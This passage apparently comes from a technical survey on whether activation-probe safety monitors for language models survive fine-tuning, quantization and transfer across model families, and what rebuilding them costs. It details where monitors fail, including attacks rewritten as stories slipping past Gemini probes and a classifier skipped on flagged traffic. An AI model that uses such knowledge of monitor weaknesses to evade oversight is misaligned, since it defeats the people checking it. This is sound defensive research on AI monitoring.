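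But the choice of monitor cannot explain every result. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, followed Duan's procedure with XSTest and the same six layers. They trained adapters on only 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught the model to answer unsafe requests with a short stock refusal. Ordinary probes' scores fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.08 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.08 to 0.10 in the 3B version. Quantization alone lowered scores by less than 0.005 in the 7B model and by 0.02 to 0.04 in the 3B one. Training on a few hundred examples thus damaged an XSTest probe more than DeepSeek's distillation on 800,000 did, so the amount of training is a poor guide to whether a probe will keep working.

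The choice of token may explain part of this. The last token of a chat prompt comes just before the reply, where training on stock refusals should have a strong effect. Tsatsos's average over eight tokens of plain text mostly covers the request. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation with probes for a text's authorship. Averaged across models, moving these probes from a base model to its final version lowered d by at most 0.15 at the tokens of the text, which would reduce an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.88. But post-training had reorganised the information at the position where the model forms its answer. No study has yet varied the token while keeping the monitor and the update fixed.

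The choice of layers probably matters less. In Tsatsos's models, a difference-of-means probe lost no more than 0.03 at any layer, and Duan's adapters caused losses across most depths.

The version on which a developer fits the probe could matter more. The evaluation-awareness direction that Heidari and colleagues tracked in Olmo3-7B turned by about 44 degrees during supervised fine-tuning and hardly moved afterwards. The geometry above implies that a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on the base model would drop to about 0.82 on any later version, while the AUROC of a probe fitted after supervised fine-tuning would barely change in later stages.

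Tsatsos's results justify trying an old harmfulness probe on a distilled or instruction-tuned successor before collecting new training data, as long as the developer resets the threshold. Given Duan's results, a brief check is enough after quantization, but every monitor needs a full test after fine-tuning, starting with the privacy monitor. If a probe fails that test and the old model is still available, realignment is the first repair to try because it takes the fewest resources.

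## Reusing a probe on a different model family

Duan's realignment works between two versions of one model, which start from the same weights. Llama and Qwen models have no weights in common, and they can differ in vector length and number of layers. A developer who wants to move a probe from one family (the source) to another (the target) relies on this argument:

1. Separately trained models organise examples alike, so texts that lie close together in one model lie close together in another.
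2. This likeness extends to the signal the monitor detects, such as whether a reply is unsafe.
3. A developer can find coordinates common to both models without labelled data from the target.
4. Therefore, a probe validated on the source is valid on the target.

There is good evidence that different models represent texts in generally similar ways, including the nearest-neighbour comparison of 24 models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, using a similarity index that is 1 when two models arrange a set of texts identically. At middle depth the index was 0.84, and shuffling one model's texts reduced it to 0.01. But a safety signal can be too small a part of an activation to affect such an index, so the second premise needs its own test.

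The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support, because a probe can keep its AUROC on the target model and still need a new threshold.

There are four ways to attempt the move, and they make different assumptions.

| Method | What the developer needs from the target | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the probe | Activations of the same length | Each position in the vector means the same in both models |
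| Learned map | Activations on unlabelled texts that the source has also processed | One formula converts between the models on the texts the monitor will see |
| Anchors | Activations on a few hundred fixed examples | A text lies at similar angles to those examples in both models |
| Fixed observer | Only the text it writes | The text contains everything the monitor needs |

### Copying the probe

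Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a probe from one runs on the other without an error. Bakker and Louizos tried this with probes from layer 25 that predict answers to multiple-choice trivia questions. The copied probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, where 0.5 is chance level, compared with 0.966 on the model they came from. Individual results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695. Unrelated directions would produce such a spread, because each can separate two classes slightly by accident, giving an AUROC above or below 0.5. Copied probes for unsafe replies averaged 0.497.

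### Learned maps

A learned map applies the idea behind Duan's realignment to unrelated models. It uses a matrix and a constant vector to turn the target model's activations into estimates of the source model's, which the old probe can then score. Researchers usually fit the map with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using 12,800 neutral texts. They then moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models, in both directions. The moved probes' AUROC above chance was 81% to 91% of that achieved by the target model's own probes.

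Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept only 65% to 79% of their separation after being moved. AUROC doesn't show all of this loss because it started near 1, as it did for Duan's probes.

Mapping between models of different sizes in the same family is easier. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) jointly fitted maps in both directions between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, with a penalty when one map failed to undo the other. They then moved a probe from the smaller model to the larger one without retraining it. Averaged over eight classification tasks, it was about as accurate as a probe fitted on the larger model.

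The name "model stitching" comes from a stricter test, in which one model finishes a computation that another started. When Pythia-160M continued from the smaller model's mapped activations, its error in predicting text was 27% higher than normal. A probe can therefore still work on mapped activations that have lost much of what a model needs to predict text. But the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so this result is weak evidence about Llama and Qwen.

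*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studied hybrid models from the Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0 families, which combine ordinary attention with layers that carry a running summary of the text. The models had to look up a word in a short list of pairs such as "mango=wood". The researchers used linear maps to replace the layers that prepare this lookup in one family with those from the other.

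In three of four directions, the repaired model reached an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.95. In the fourth, from Granite-4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B, it reached 0.46, compared with 0.75 for the intact model under the same conditions. Models with different designs can therefore share a working part, which supports the idea that they are broadly similar, but the test involved looking up a word rather than detecting a safety signal.

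### The texts used to fit the map

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether a developer can find common coordinates without labels. They moved three tools between their 11 models and varied the unlabelled texts used to fit the maps. One tool, a refusal direction, was for steering. The other two, a sentiment probe and a correctness direction that ranks candidate answers to a question, read activations.

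For correctness, the reported score is the share of the target model's improvement with its own direction that the moved direction recovers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers 53% of science questions from the ARC benchmark correctly unaided, and 69% with its own correctness direction. A moved direction that raised its accuracy to 61% would recover half the gain.

| Texts used to fit the map | ARC gain recovered | TruthfulQA gain recovered | Sentiment accuracy (own probe: 89.5%) |
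|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled task texts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar texts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths questions only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

The first row is surprising because the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. But the map was fitted only on questions. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the fitting data had no examples of how the two models represent answers.

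A ridge map strongly shrinks directions in which its training texts hardly vary. If the squared deviations from the mean along an axis add up to s, and the penalty is λ, the map keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of anything on that axis. For example, if s is 9λ on one axis and λ/9 on another, the map keeps 0.9 of the first component and 0.1 of the second. A probe direction of (1, 1) then becomes (0.9, 0.1), which is 64% as long and points mostly along the first axis.

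Armstrong and colleagues call this remaining share of the length the coverage score, and computing it requires no target labels. When the score for the refusal direction was at least 0.95, the moved direction recovered an average of 99% of the target's own steering effect, compared with 4% when the score was below 0.8. The map fitted on ordinary questions had a score of only 0.58 for the ARC direction.

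The premise of common coordinates therefore holds only for texts like those used to fit the map. Consistent with this, Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts their probes had to classify.

Whether the method saves labelling depends on the tool. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's training texts raised the recovery of refusal steering from 54% to 102%. But choosing those prompts requires knowing which ones are harmful, and a developer who knows that can compute the target's own refusal direction from the same 32 prompts. That direction recovered 97%. For correctness, the saving was modest: the moved ARC direction saved labelling about 25 questions in the target.

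Two earlier systems also learn a new component for each target. Armstrong and colleagues describe work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who used maps fitted on each task's data to move steering vectors between models of up to three billion parameters. Bakker and Louizos describe ACT-ViT, which gives each language model its own linear adapter and feeds the adapters' outputs to a shared network pretrained on labelled activations from several models.

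### Anchors

Anchors avoid learning anything about the target. Bakker and Louizos, building on an idea that Moschella and colleagues had published in 2023, run the same few hundred examples through every model. They then describe each new text by how far it lies from each of these anchors. The distance between activations u and v is the angle between them:

distance = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) ).

With 300 anchors, each text is represented by a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's vector length. The seventeenth angle is always measured from the seventeenth anchor, so it has a comparable meaning in every model. The developer fits a probe to the angles from the source model and applies it unchanged to the angles from the target model.

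The example below shows how this works with two anchors, P and Q. Model B arranges texts exactly as model A does, but its whole space is rotated by 90 degrees.

| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B | Angle to P in both | Angle to Q in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor P | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0° | 90° |
| Anchor Q | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 90° | 0° |
| Harmful request | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 27° | 63° |
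| Harmless request | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | 63° | 27° |

In model A, the ordinary probe x₁ − x₂ gives the harmful request a score of 1 and the harmless one −1. In model B, the same probe gives both requests a score of −3. A probe that subtracts the angle to P from the angle to Q is positive for the harmful request and negative for the harmless one in both models.

The moved probe may still fail on a third model. Suppose that model C has the same anchors as A but places the harmful request at (1, 2) and the harmless one at (2, 1). The moved probe would label the harmful request harmless and the harmless one harmful, although a new probe trained on C would separate them perfectly. The method relies on the harmful request lying nearer to P in every model, and only labelled examples from the target model can confirm that it does.

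The distances could come from a single layer, but then the developer would have to decide which layer of the target corresponds to which layer of the source. Bakker and Louizos instead join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angle:

g(x) = (h₁(x), h₂(x), …, h_L(x)),

where h_ℓ(x) is the activation at layer ℓ and L is the number of layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, which the 300 anchors reduce to 300 angles.

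Joining the activations from all layers removes the need to choose a layer, but it doesn't weight the layers equally. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so a layer whose activations have 10 times the norm counts for 100 times as much. Activation norms usually grow with depth, so the late layers probably dominate.

Joining the layers was also convenient but not necessary. On one set of unsafe replies, probes at a relative depth of 0.8 in both models scored 0.851, compared with 0.864 for the joined version. On another set, they scored 0.804, compared with 0.836 for the joined version.

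### How much of the signal survives the move

Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of probe. The trivia probes read the last token of a multiple-choice question and predict which option is correct. The safety probes read a model's reply and predict whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, labels it unsafe. The maths probes read the first 128 tokens of a solution and predict whether the final answer will be right. They tested the trivia and safety probes on six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the maths probes on four models, including OLMo and Gemma.

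Each target could receive probes from several source models. The table shows the average over all of them and the result for one selected source. Bakker and Louizos selected this source by testing each source's probe on the other source models and keeping the best. This uses no target labels, but it requires labelled data from several models.

| Task | Target's own anchored probe | Average moved probe | Selected moved probe | Margin over chance kept |
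|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia from MMLU, two options | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Trivia from TruthfulQA, two options | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Correct maths solution | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

The last column uses the selected probe. For BeaverTails, the calculation is (0.864 − 0.5)/(0.949 − 0.5) = 0.364/0.449 = 81%. Bakker and Louizos's main result, that moved probes keep at least 85%, holds on average within each kind of task but not for every dataset.

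The loss is larger when measured by recall. At a false positive rate of 10%, the target's own probes caught 82.0% of the unsafe BeaverTails replies, while the selected moved probes caught 63.5%. The monitor therefore misses about twice as many unsafe replies (36.5% instead of 18%), which is a more useful description of the loss for a developer than "81% kept".

Probes worked almost as well when moved between model families as when moved within one. On the safety tasks, they averaged 0.808 between families and 0.849 within a family. Probes moved between Qwen models and the other two families worked as well as those moved within these groups. The choice of source model mattered more than whether the families matched. Probes from Mistral-7B averaged 0.664 on other models, while those from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.876.

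Bakker and Louizos tested whether models arrange the anchors themselves in similar ways, and the results were less uniform. They hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them between two models using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. For Toxic-chat, they matched 46.8% within a family but only 5.3% between families, which is still far above chance.

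*Rift* (2026) reports similar success with a deception probe in relative coordinates. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 over six moves between model families. It also worked when the method of prompting the model to lie changed. Because a prompt asked for these lies, the probe could be detecting that the model is following the request, and the result may not extend to a model that deceives unprompted.

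### From a 1B model to a 70B model

The most striking successful transfer was between two sizes of Llama. Bakker and Louizos fitted a probe to identify the correct option on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It had an AUROC of 0.948 on the larger model, compared with 0.960 for a probe fitted on that model. A developer could apparently use labelled data to fit a probe on a model that costs very little to run, then use the probe on a larger one.

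The same probe scored only 0.682 on the 1B model it came from. One likely explanation is that the probe partly detects the option the model is about to choose. Probes for this upcoming choice move between models almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. If the target model nearly always chooses correctly, a probe for its choice is also a good probe for the correct option. Across 36 combinations of target and trivia dataset, the target's accuracy and the AUROC of the moved probes had a rank correlation of 0.976.

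If this explanation is right, the trivia results are weaker evidence than they appear that a truthfulness signal transfers between models. A monitor has to work when the model is about to give a wrong answer, but a probe that detects which answer the model is about to choose would fail in those cases.

The explanation does not account for the probe's score of 0.505 in the opposite direction, from 70B to 1B. A probe for the coming choice should have scored somewhat higher, because the 1B model is right more often than chance.

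### Where the premises fail

Moved trivia probes did well on three models outside the original pool of six, averaging 0.902 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.936 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.944 on GPT-OSS-20B. Moved probes for the other tasks did worse. In the next table, the target model's own probes use the same anchors as the moved ones.

| Target and task | Moved probe | Target's own probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, correct maths solution | 0.524 | 0.787 |
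| GPT-OSS-20B, BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.852 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Toxic-chat | 0.669 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-3-12B, BeaverTails | 0.630 | 0.856 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Toxic-chat | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| OLMo-3-7B, BeaverTails | 0.792 | 0.951 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Toxic-chat | 0.876 | 0.896 |

The maths result for GPT-OSS is the clearest failure. Fitting the probes on 1,000 examples instead of 2,000 changed little, with the moved probe scoring 0.531 and the model's own probe 0.785. A linear probe can therefore find the maths signal in GPT-OSS from the angles to the anchors. GPT-OSS also organises trivia similarly enough to the other models for the moved trivia probes to work. But the similarity doesn't extend to the maths signal, as in the example of model C.

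Bakker and Louizos suggest that the cause may be GPT-OSS's mixture-of-experts design, which no other model in the maths test has. Another possible cause is that GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it replies. After 128 tokens it is probably still exploring the problem, while the other models have begun to write their solutions, so a probe fitted on half-written solutions would be applied to a different kind of text. Testing GPT-OSS at the start of its final reply would help separate these explanations.

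The safety failures on Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS seem to contradict the same premise, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-OSS wrote unsafe replies to only 1.5% of the BeaverTails test prompts, or 3 out of 200 in each run. An AUROC based on three positive examples is very unreliable, and the standard error was 0.126. Toxic-chat provides about 20 unsafe replies per run. On that dataset, the moved probe does worse on GPT-OSS than the model's own probe, but the model's own probe reaches only 0.731, so a weak signal is part of the problem. On Gemma-3, the Toxic-chat result varied so much between runs (standard error 0.114) that the average is a poor guide to what a developer would get.

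Probes moved to Llama-3.2-3B fail on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464, slightly worse than guessing, although a probe fitted on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. This too is a failure of the second premise, because the correct option is readable but not where the other models' probes measure. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of these questions correctly, the lowest of the six models, so a probe that tracks the answer the model is about to choose would be close to chance at identifying the correct one.

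The 1B Llama model is an exception to the general similarity between models that the argument assumes. Its signal is so weak that any probe moved from another model would have little to detect.

Transfer through common coordinates can also fail. When Bakker and Louizos changed the data as well as the model, the selected probe scored 0.651 moving from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 0.796 in the opposite direction. BeaverTails contains curated prompts, while Toxic-chat contains real conversations, which lay further from the nearest anchor. Learned maps have a similar coverage problem, but the remedy worked less well here. Drawing half the anchors from each dataset improved recall in the weaker direction, but it lowered the average AUROC from 0.750 to 0.704 in a version of the test that computed anchors differently.

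### What the old validation is worth

So far, no measure that works without labels reliably warns developers before deployment that a moved probe will fail. Such a warning could make occasional failures acceptable. Bakker and Louizos tested whether moved probes work better between models that arrange the anchors more similarly. The rank correlation between this similarity and AUROC was 0.146, with a confidence interval that included zero. Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score detects a badly chosen set of texts, but for a given set it does not predict which pairs of models the probe will transfer well between. For refusal, the correlation between the score and probe performance across pairs was −0.05.

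The recall figures above assume a threshold that gives a false positive rate of exactly 10% on the target model, and finding that threshold takes labelled harmless cases from the target. The source model's threshold could give a very different rate. Bakker and Louizos found direct evidence that the angles are scaled differently in different models. Small neural networks used as safety probes had AUROCs of only 0.577 and 0.629 after being moved to another model. Rescaling the target's angles by their average and spread over the anchors raised these to 0.765 and 0.780. Linear probes kept their ranking of cases without this correction, but they could still need a new threshold.

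The portability argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. A probe validated on one model is a good candidate for another, often without new training data, but it needs to be validated again. A probe that fails on the new model looks the same as one that works until someone tests it on labelled examples from that model.

### A fixed observer model

A developer can monitor different models without moving the probe. One open model, the observer, reads the text that another model, the generator, produces, and the probe reads the observer's activations. The developer can then replace the generator without changing the observer, the probe or the layer it reads. This also works when the developer cannot access the generator's activations.

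Gupta and Buscaldi used observers, models that read another model's text, to find the token at which a hallucination begins. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level is the share of positive tokens. The area was 0.471 when Gemma 2 2B read text by SmolLM2-1.7B, compared with at most 0.38 for classifiers on SmolLM2's own activations. But Gemma 2 is the more capable model, so it may have scored higher because it knows more facts.

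They therefore also had the small SmolLM2 read text by Mistral-7B.

| Classifier | Mistral's own activations | SmolLM2 reading Mistral's text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with label-order rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with label-order rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |
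| Chance | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The label-order rules exclude impossible sequences, such as a hallucination that continues before it has begun. The observer did better with these rules, while Mistral's own activations did better without them. Gupta and Buscaldi ran the test only once, on 57 hallucination onsets, so the difference between the best results, 0.242 and 0.221, could easily be chance. Even so, a model a quarter of Mistral's size came close using only the text.

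An observer can work this well because many safety-relevant properties are properties of the text. Whether a request is harmful depends on the request itself, which the observer receives just as the generator does. The same holds for unsafe replies in Bakker and Louizos's tests, since Llama Guard assigned the labels based on the prompt and reply. If the observer has learned the relevant fact, its probe can also detect a false statement by picking up the observer's own truthfulness signal.

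The observer model can detect the generator's internal state only through its effect on the text. Suppose the generator writes "The capital of Connecticut is New Haven" once as a guess and once to deceive. The observer receives the same tokens and computes the same activations both times, so no probe on the observer can tell the two cases apart. A probe on the generator might, because the generator's activations may differ between the two cases.

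The observer is also limited before a reply begins, because it has only the request, while the generator's internal state may already reflect uncertainty about the answer or a likely refusal. The observer can estimate that a question is hard or that models usually decline such a request, but it cannot detect that this particular generator is about to answer. An observer can therefore replace a harmfulness monitor more easily than a refusal monitor. It can check a reply against facts it has learned, but it cannot access the generator's uncertainty about other facts.

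## What it costs to build monitors again for every model

When an old probe fails on a new model and realignment does not fix it, the developer has to rebuild the monitor (re-derivation). A probe that still works saves only part of this effort, because the developer must still validate it on the new model.

| Step | What it consumes | What carries over from the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting labelled examples | Time of experts or of a judge model | Labels on prompts, but not on the model's own behaviour |
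| Computing activations | One pass of the new model over every example | Nothing |
| Choosing a layer and a probe design | One fit per layer, or thousands for a design search | Often the design, sometimes the relative depth |
| Fitting | Seconds to minutes of computing | Nothing |
| Setting a threshold | Thousands of harmless requests | The requests, but not the threshold |
| Validation | Many more examples than fitting | Examples with labels on prompts |
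| Adversarial testing | Hundreds or thousands of hours | Recorded attacks |

Fitting the probes is the quickest step. Once Wang and colleagues had labels and activations, they trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 30 seconds.

Validating a probe takes much more data than fitting it. Kramár and colleagues fitted their Gemini probes on 3,175 examples and used about 68,000 others to set thresholds and measure errors. Experts did not have to label most of these individually, because about 41,000 were ordinary short requests that the researchers treated as harmless and about 21,000 came from applying known jailbreaks to existing attacks. But a new model has to process them all, including 1,014 harmless prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens each.

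Validation needs so many examples because false positive rates have to be low, and low rates are hard to measure. To estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a developer needs about

0.01 × 0.99 × (1.96/0.002)² ≈ 9,500

harmless requests. Measuring a recall of 75% to within 3 points takes only about 800 harmful requests, but these are much harder to obtain.

Adversarial testing can take the most work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of probes and text classifiers that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons, such as biological weapons. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat it, and found one serious weakness. Testing can also reveal simpler mistakes. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a probe classed a remark about taking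 a food delivery through an emergency exit as high stakes.

The developer also has to check that the monitor runs on all the traffic it should cover. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that for almost a year, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with a contractor's staff, because the traffic carried an "internal use" flag.

### Labels on prompts and labels on behaviour

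Developers can reuse the label "harmful" when they build a monitor for a new model, because it describes the request and stays correct whichever model reads it. They can't reliably reuse the label "wrong", because it describes one model's answer and the new model may answer the same question correctly.

| Signal | What the label describes | Reusable for a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | A statement | Yes |
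| Harmfulness | A request | Yes |
| Refusal | The model's reply | No, but a program can usually assign a new label |
| Error | The model's answer | No, but grading is automatic if a reference answer exists |
| Deception | The model's reply and what the model believes | No, and new labels are hard to assign |

The old model's answers are a poor substitute for the new model's, as Lee and colleagues' failed test with prewritten answers suggests.

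For their tests on unsafe replies, Bakker and Louizos used Llama Guard to label each model's own replies. This takes little effort if a judge model is accurate enough, but the behaviour being monitored can be rare. At the rate they found for GPT-OSS-20B on BeaverTails, collecting 150 unsafe replies would take about 10,000 prompts. Errors can also be too common, and several models solved so few maths problems that Bakker and Louizos had to use a different group of models for that task.

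Monitors that read replies may also need rebuilding more often than those that read prompts. In a small check on 12 combinations of model, monitor and update, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the reply and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

### A budget for twelve releases a year

Suppose a developer releases twelve models a year and has four monitors, each with 1,000 labelled examples, and that a person needs two minutes per label. The harmfulness and high-stakes monitors use labels on prompts, while the error and deception monitors use labels on behaviour.

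| Item | Calculation | Total for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting every label again | 4 × 1,000 × 12 = 48,000 labels | 1,600 hours |
| Reusing the labels on prompts | 2,000 + 2 × 1,000 × 12 = 26,000 labels | 870 hours |
| Searching the layers and fitting | 48 × 30 seconds | 24 minutes of computing |
| 1,736 hours of adversarial testing per release | 12 × 1,736 | 20,800 hours |

Reusing labels nearly halves the number of new labels needed, and almost all of the remaining ones are for the two behaviour monitors. A thousand labels per monitor is enough to fit a probe but too few to measure a 1% false positive rate precisely, so in practice the monitors would need more.

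The last row shows what it would cost to repeat Anthropic's testing in full for every release. A developer could instead replay recorded attacks, which takes only computing time. Cunningham and colleagues have about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they never used for training. But recorded attacks cannot show how people would adapt to the new monitor, so some fresh testing is still necessary. The amount of fresh testing will affect the budget more than any choice about layers.

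Twelve releases a year is realistic. Anthropic published system cards (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, then a report on Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) on 2 October. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were also out by then, making at least six releases in just over four months. Not every product needs its own probes, though. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so one set of probes could serve both.

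Frequent releases also give a monitor less time to repay its cost. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) works this out for probes that save money by stopping an AI agent's attempt at a task when it is likely to fail. The task itself reveals whether an attempt succeeded, so the labels are free, but each one requires a complete attempt. The number of attempts needed to break even is

N = C_data / (s·C − C_mon),

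where C_data is the cost of collecting the data and building the probe, C is the average cost of an attempt, s is the share of that cost the probe saves, and C_mon is the cost of monitoring one attempt. Suppose the data cost as much as 2,000 attempts, the probe saves 10% and monitoring costs 1%. The developer then breaks even after 2,000/0.09 ≈ 22,000 attempts. With a new model every month, the developer would have to run that many each month. Logs of past attempts would reduce the cost, but a new model has none on its release day.

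Developers have said little about what they spend on retraining probes. Cunningham and colleagues ran their experiments with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, then guarded Sonnet 4.5 with a probe on that model's activations. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying new probes to detect misuse, and according to Cyber Security News, six cybersecurity probes accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4.6. None of these accounts gives the cost of a new set of probes.

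### How Google built probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed account of building probes for a model in wide use. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. The probes always read the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers focused on how to combine the scores from different tokens rather than on finding a better layer.

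Combining token scores is difficult because a harmful request can be a tiny part of a very long prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,900 score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens would give 10.

The next table compares several designs. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The overall error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

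| Classifier | Prompts used for training | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | Short | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | Short | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe | Short and long | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Highest average over ten tokens, with attention | Short | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Design from an automated search | Short | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 6.1% | 2.04% |

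Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. A developer who retrains for every release would pay this extra cost each time. The better designs achieve similar results when trained only on short prompts.

The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. The search tried about 2,500 designs and closed about half the gap in error between the original attention probe and the best possible performance. Its final design was statistically no better than the researchers' own best design.

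They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best run. This typically reduced the error by only 0.003, while the best and simplest designs differed by 0.039. A developer short of time should therefore work on the design first.

A probe's design also seems to transfer between models better than a fitted probe. On unrelated classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, the designs from AlphaEvolve beat logistic regression by an average of 3.1 percentage points in AUROC. The developer may therefore need to search for a design only once and then refit it for each release.

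Saving activations from a single layer makes it practical to search over monitor designs. For 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, at two bytes per number, one layer's activations take up about 4 gigabytes and all 32 layers' take up 131 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues saved one layer's activations to disk and tested new designs without running Gemini again.

A probe can work in a cascade with a more expensive classifier. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe decides cases below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides those in between. Consulting Flash on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

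Cunningham and colleagues' system escalates any exchange that scores above a threshold. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier and would have refused only 0.05%. This kind of cascade corrects many false alarms, but it misses any harmful request that an outdated probe scores too low to escalate.

The Gemini probes also remain vulnerable to deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%.

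### What a small fall in AUROC can hide

A developer who checks only AUROC may keep a monitor that misses many more harmful requests after an update. Duan also measured recall at fixed false positive rates, and the table gives the median changes over all updates.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (XSTest prompts) | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 |
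| High stakes | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 |
| Harmfulness | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 |
| Privacy | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 |

The high-stakes probes lost little AUROC but had the largest fall in recall at a 1% false positive rate. AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A fall of 0.117 in recall at every rate below 1% would therefore lower AUROC by only about 0.001. But a monitor that handles mostly harmless traffic has to operate at those low rates.

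The privacy probes lost less recall at a 1% false positive rate, probably because their recall was already low. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for turned probes, an AUROC of 0.848 corresponds to a recall of about 0.19 at that rate.

Suppose a high-stakes monitor scans a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Duan does not report the recall before the updates, but the same formula estimates it at about 0.75 from the original AUROC of 0.983.

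| Situation | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 75 | 25 | 10,000 |
| After it, with the threshold reset to 1% false positives | 63 | 37 | 10,000 |
| After it, with the threshold lowered to catch 75 again | 75 | 25 | About 25,000 |

The monitor misses about 50% more requests, or raises two and a half times as many false alarms, while its AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.969. If the developer does not reset the threshold, both kinds of error could change.

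Duan's recall figures are rough because each monitor had at most about 150 harmless test examples, so a 1% false positive rate means flagging one or two of them. But the bell-curve formula, which uses only the AUROCs, predicts a similar fall in recall of about 0.13 for the high-stakes probes.

### Four ways to save

**A fixed rule for the layer** saves very little labour because searching for a layer is quick, and developers still need labels even with the intrinsic-dimension rule. A fixed layer mainly saves storage, as in Google's case.

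**Reading all layers** means the developer doesn't have to choose a layer for each model. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on recorded jailbreaks, about 1.4% of attacks got past a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and probes on fewer layers always did worse. Reading the extra layers adds negligible computation when the monitor runs. By their estimate, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion. Training is harder because there are more activations, and the developer must still fit and validate the probe for each model. Combining all layers with anchors can remove the need to fit the probe again, but the developer must still validate it.

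**Predicting which monitors will fail** lets a developer test those first. Simple rules already help. In Duan's data, skipping every quantized model would have avoided a third of the tests and missed about 2% of the big drops in AUROC. Testing only the privacy monitors after fine-tuning would have taken 17% of the tests and found about 45% of the big drops.

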